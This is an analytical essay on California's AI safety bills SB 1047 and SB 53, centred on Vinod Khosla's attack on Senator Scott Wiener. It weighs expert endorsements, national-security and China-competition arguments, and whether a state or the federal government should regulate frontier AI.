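Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, was much narrower. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that it dropped the most controversial part of SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm from their models. SB 53 mainly required large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

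Removing liability took away the opponents' main complaint, and Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign the new bill at about 75 percent. But the industry kept lobbying against it, and Transformer noted that the complaints had changed to suit the new text. This shift gives some support to Hendrycks's 2024 claim that venture capitalists would probably oppose SB 1047 "irrespective of its content". It is less damaging to OpenAI, which had argued mainly for national rules all along.

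There is little evidence yet of how SB 53 has affected startups. Investors have not lost interest in AI, and The Next Web reported that Khosla Ventures itself was raising up to $5.5 billion in 2026. But investors were putting large sums into AI companies everywhere, which would make any harm from one state's law hard to detect. Venture capital totals are also weak evidence of whether a small company has lost access to a model it needed.

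Even good evidence about SB 53 could not settle the argument over SB 1047. The most plausible harm to startups was that larger companies would withhold models for fear of liability for changes other people made to them. SB 53 does not create that liability or let the state block a risky release, so a company that publishes its weights under SB 53 might have kept them private under SB 1047.

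## Khosla's attack on Wiener and the senator's reply

Khosla attacked Wiener on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, in late October 2024, about a month after Newsom's veto. According to *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author* in Founders' Daily Briefing, a newsletter for entrepreneurs, he called Wiener "clueless" about AI's national security dangers and argued that a state legislator lacked the expertise to handle global risks. He also said he supported Wiener's work on housing.

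The newsletter quotes only one word of Khosla's, "clueless," and paraphrases the rest. The exact day of his remarks is uncertain. Loizos and Gove released a recording of an interview with him at the conference as a podcast episode, *Live from Disrupt*. The documented attack is spoken. There is no known 2024 post on X in which Khosla attacks the bill or Wiener, and his argument there with Andreessen in March was about open-source AI.

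As reported, Khosla attacked Wiener without mentioning any provision of the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), by contrast, had criticized the bill itself in an August letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They acknowledged that the latest amendments had added "flexibility and clarity" but said that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained. Wiener could act on a complaint like that, but not on being called clueless, especially after the veto. Still, Khosla's remarks contained an argument about who should make decisions on AI, and it deserves an answer regardless of his tone.

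### Who wrote the bill

Wiener called the remarks arrogant and said he had worked with leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton in drafting the bill. This is also the newsletter's paraphrase, so he may have claimed less than "drafting" suggests.

Hinton endorsed the bill. In the press release that launched it, Wiener's office quoted Hinton as saying that it "takes a very sensible approach" and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". In August he signed a letter of support with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, as Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*. There is no public evidence that Hinton wrote or edited any of the bill's text, though he could have given advice in private.

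Bengio seems to have been closer to the process. At the launch he called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", so he had been advising lawmakers on the subject. By August he was also cooperating with Wiener's office on publicity, since it helped arrange his Fortune article, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Bengio wrote there that "leading AI and legal experts" had helped develop the bill, but he did not say that he was one of them.

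The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, credits the bill's three sponsors with many of the specifics and says that one of them, an economic policy group, came up with CalCompute. It also quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology. The blog's author says that his former girlfriend once had to explain AI risk to Wiener, and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office.

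The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, but they would have had good reason to publicize Hinton's help if he had written part of it. Wiener had described the bill's origins similarly. According to Semafor, he wrote in August 2024 that it "began as a grassroots effort with help from folks in SF's hacker houses", meaning the shared homes where young programmers live and work. In his reply to Khosla, he named Hinton, the bill's most eminent supporter, though Hinton was probably not among those most involved.

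### Did Wiener know enough?

Legislators write laws about medicines, bridges and banks without being experts in any of them. They need to ask the right people and use the answers well.

Wiener's record on this is fairly good. He published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it. According to Recall's summary of his own session at Disrupt, *The future of AI governance, with SB 1047 architect Sen. Scott Wiener* (2024), he said he had made significant changes after working with GitHub, Anthropic and others, and had never expected the first version to pass as it stood. He also rejected some of what AI safety advocates wanted. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener listed three ideas that "major voices in the AI space" had promoted and he had rejected: automatic liability for any damage, a state licence before release, and a right for any member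 of the public to sue.

In that letter, Wiener also described the danger more carefully than Khosla's insult would suggest. He wrote that existing models could not cause the catastrophes the bill described, that the next generation probably could not either, and that perhaps no frontier model ever would. In that last case, he said, developers would have few obligations beyond testing.

The letter also contains some evidence for Khosla, although it shows mistakes about the law and the industry, and his complaint was about national security. More than three months after introducing the bill, Wiener conceded that its wording might burden the small developers and academics it was supposed to protect. In July he described the Attorney General's powers incorrectly. A more experienced drafter might have avoided these mistakes.

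On national security, the bill had two well-qualified supporters from the start. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it dealt with the most dangerous near-term risks to national security "in practical and feasible ways". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, welcomed its cybersecurity rules because an adversary might steal a powerful model from a leading laboratory. Wiener's office chose these endorsements for a press release, so they don't show what security experts in general thought, but they make it hard to argue that only someone ignorant of national security could have supported the bill.

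Endorsements from AI researchers are weaker evidence than Wiener's reply implied. Equally distinguished researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, opposed the bill, and being good at building neural networks does not necessarily make someone good at making law. In his article, for example, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' "self-assessments of risk", then wrote in the next paragraph that companies must not "grade their own homework". The two statements can be reconciled, because the bill would have backed the self-assessments with legal duties, but Bengio did not explain this.

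Khosla would also fail the standard he applied to Wiener. He has followed AI for decades and knows the companies well, but he is an investor, and his claims about China and security need the same specialist support he thought Wiener lacked.

### Did the bill miss the real danger?

Khosla had long treated China as the main danger from AI, and that is probably what he meant by national security. But he had also described biological and cyber risks, both of which the bill dealt with, as real concerns. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reports that he did so at an earlier conference, where he also said he would ban TikTok "in a nano-second".

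A better version of Khosla's argument is that the bill could make the United States less safe even if Wiener is right about every hazard in it. California can regulate companies that do business there, but it can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing. If American developers have to spend time on tests and paperwork while Chinese developers do not, the bill shifts the race slightly in China's favour, and a Chinese laboratory that gets ahead may build a dangerous model anyway.

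The strength of that argument depends on how much delay the bill would have caused. Wiener expected very little. The bill did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model, and he wrote that the testing they already did "would substantially meet the requirements". Hinton, Bengio and their co-signatories added that comparable rules in Europe and China were more restrictive. This helps answer the claim that only Americans would be held back, although a government can relax its rules for a laboratory it wants to win.

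One difficulty with Wiener's position is that if the leading companies were already doing nearly everything the bill required, it would have burdened them little but also changed little. He answered that competition would increase the pressure to move quickly and that the law would stop developers from cutting corners later. This is plausible, but it means that the law would have slowed companies down when the race was closest, which is when Khosla thinks delay is most dangerous and Wiener thinks carelessness is most likely. Neither man's expertise resolves that disagreement, which depends on how far ahead the American laboratories are and how likely a careless release is to cause a catastrophe.

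### Should a state decide?

Khosla's best point was about Wiener's office. Defence and foreign policy are federal responsibilities, and a state senator doesn't have the federal government's intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to consult. This would also explain Khosla's compliment about housing. State legislatures routinely handle zoning and building rules, so he could admire Wiener's work there and still think the senator had strayed outside his field.

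The objection can also be made on democratic grounds. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A law binding those companies would in practice have governed AI for the whole country, although people in the other 49 states have no vote in California's elections. Wiener could point to a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. The poll is good evidence that Californians wanted the bill, but not that people elsewhere had agreed to it.

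Lessig concluded from the same concentration of companies that there was "no better place to take an early lead". He was right that a law works best where the companies are, but this doesn't answer the worry about everybody else.

In his open letter of May 2024, Wiener wrote that he would be "very happy" to see a binding federal law, and that it would most likely preempt (override) his bill. Bengio also preferred federal rules, but supported the state bill because Congress was "gridlocked". So Khosla and Wiener agreed more than their exchange suggests, but differed over what should happen while Congress did nothing.

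Hardly anyone thought Congress was close to passing a law, which would have been a sensible reason to wait. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, saw "little prospect" of an end to the gridlock. He objected to the bill for a different reason, saying in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that he was "just not sure the benefits are worth the costs". This is a more serious challenge than Khosla's, because it would apply equally to a federal bill with the same contents.

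States also already decide some of these questions through negligence law. If an AI model helped someone kill people in Los Angeles, a state court could rule on whether the developer was negligent, even without SB 1047. It is hard to see why it would take a national security expert to let the Attorney General bring such a case.

Khosla's objection is more convincing against the rule that developers must protect their models from well-funded thieves, who might well work for a foreign government. State officials would have had to judge defences against spies without knowing what the federal government knew about those spies. But Khosla also wanted compulsory protection for leading models, so his objection here was to the state imposing it. A federal rule would have been better, but in 2024 the choice was between California's rule and none.

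### Wiener and Khosla since the exchange

Wiener continued to say that he would accept national rules. At a conference in Washington in February 2026, he argued that SB 53, his narrower 2025 law, would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By then President Trump had issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Wiener called it "absurd" and "actually outrageous" that the federal government could decline to act and also stop the states from acting, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

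Wiener's complaint is fair against anyone who opposed SB 1047 because they considered AI safety a federal matter. That argument depended on federal rules replacing state ones. Khosla told Fortune the following month that he mostly agreed with the administration's AI policy, but he has not explained what should protect the public if there are neither federal nor state rules.

Khosla has since insulted members of Congress in similar terms. In an X post of uncertain date, he responded to warnings about AI from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. He called them "morons" who would "stop all the good AI can do to protect their religion", according to Parwaz Radio's *'Bad outcomes': Indian-origin billionaire Vinod Khosla blasts Ro Khanna, Bernie Sanders*, though he acknowledged that their intentions were good. He also used "religion"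 to describe the effective altruism of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

Sanders and Khanna are federal legislators, so Khosla could not have dismissed them for holding state office. The post suggests that he objects to politicians at any level of government who dwell on AI's dangers, and that Wiener's state office was only part of what annoyed him. But one angry post is weak evidence. Khosla had also approved of President Biden's federal reporting rules, so he can accept federal action on AI when he thinks it is balanced.
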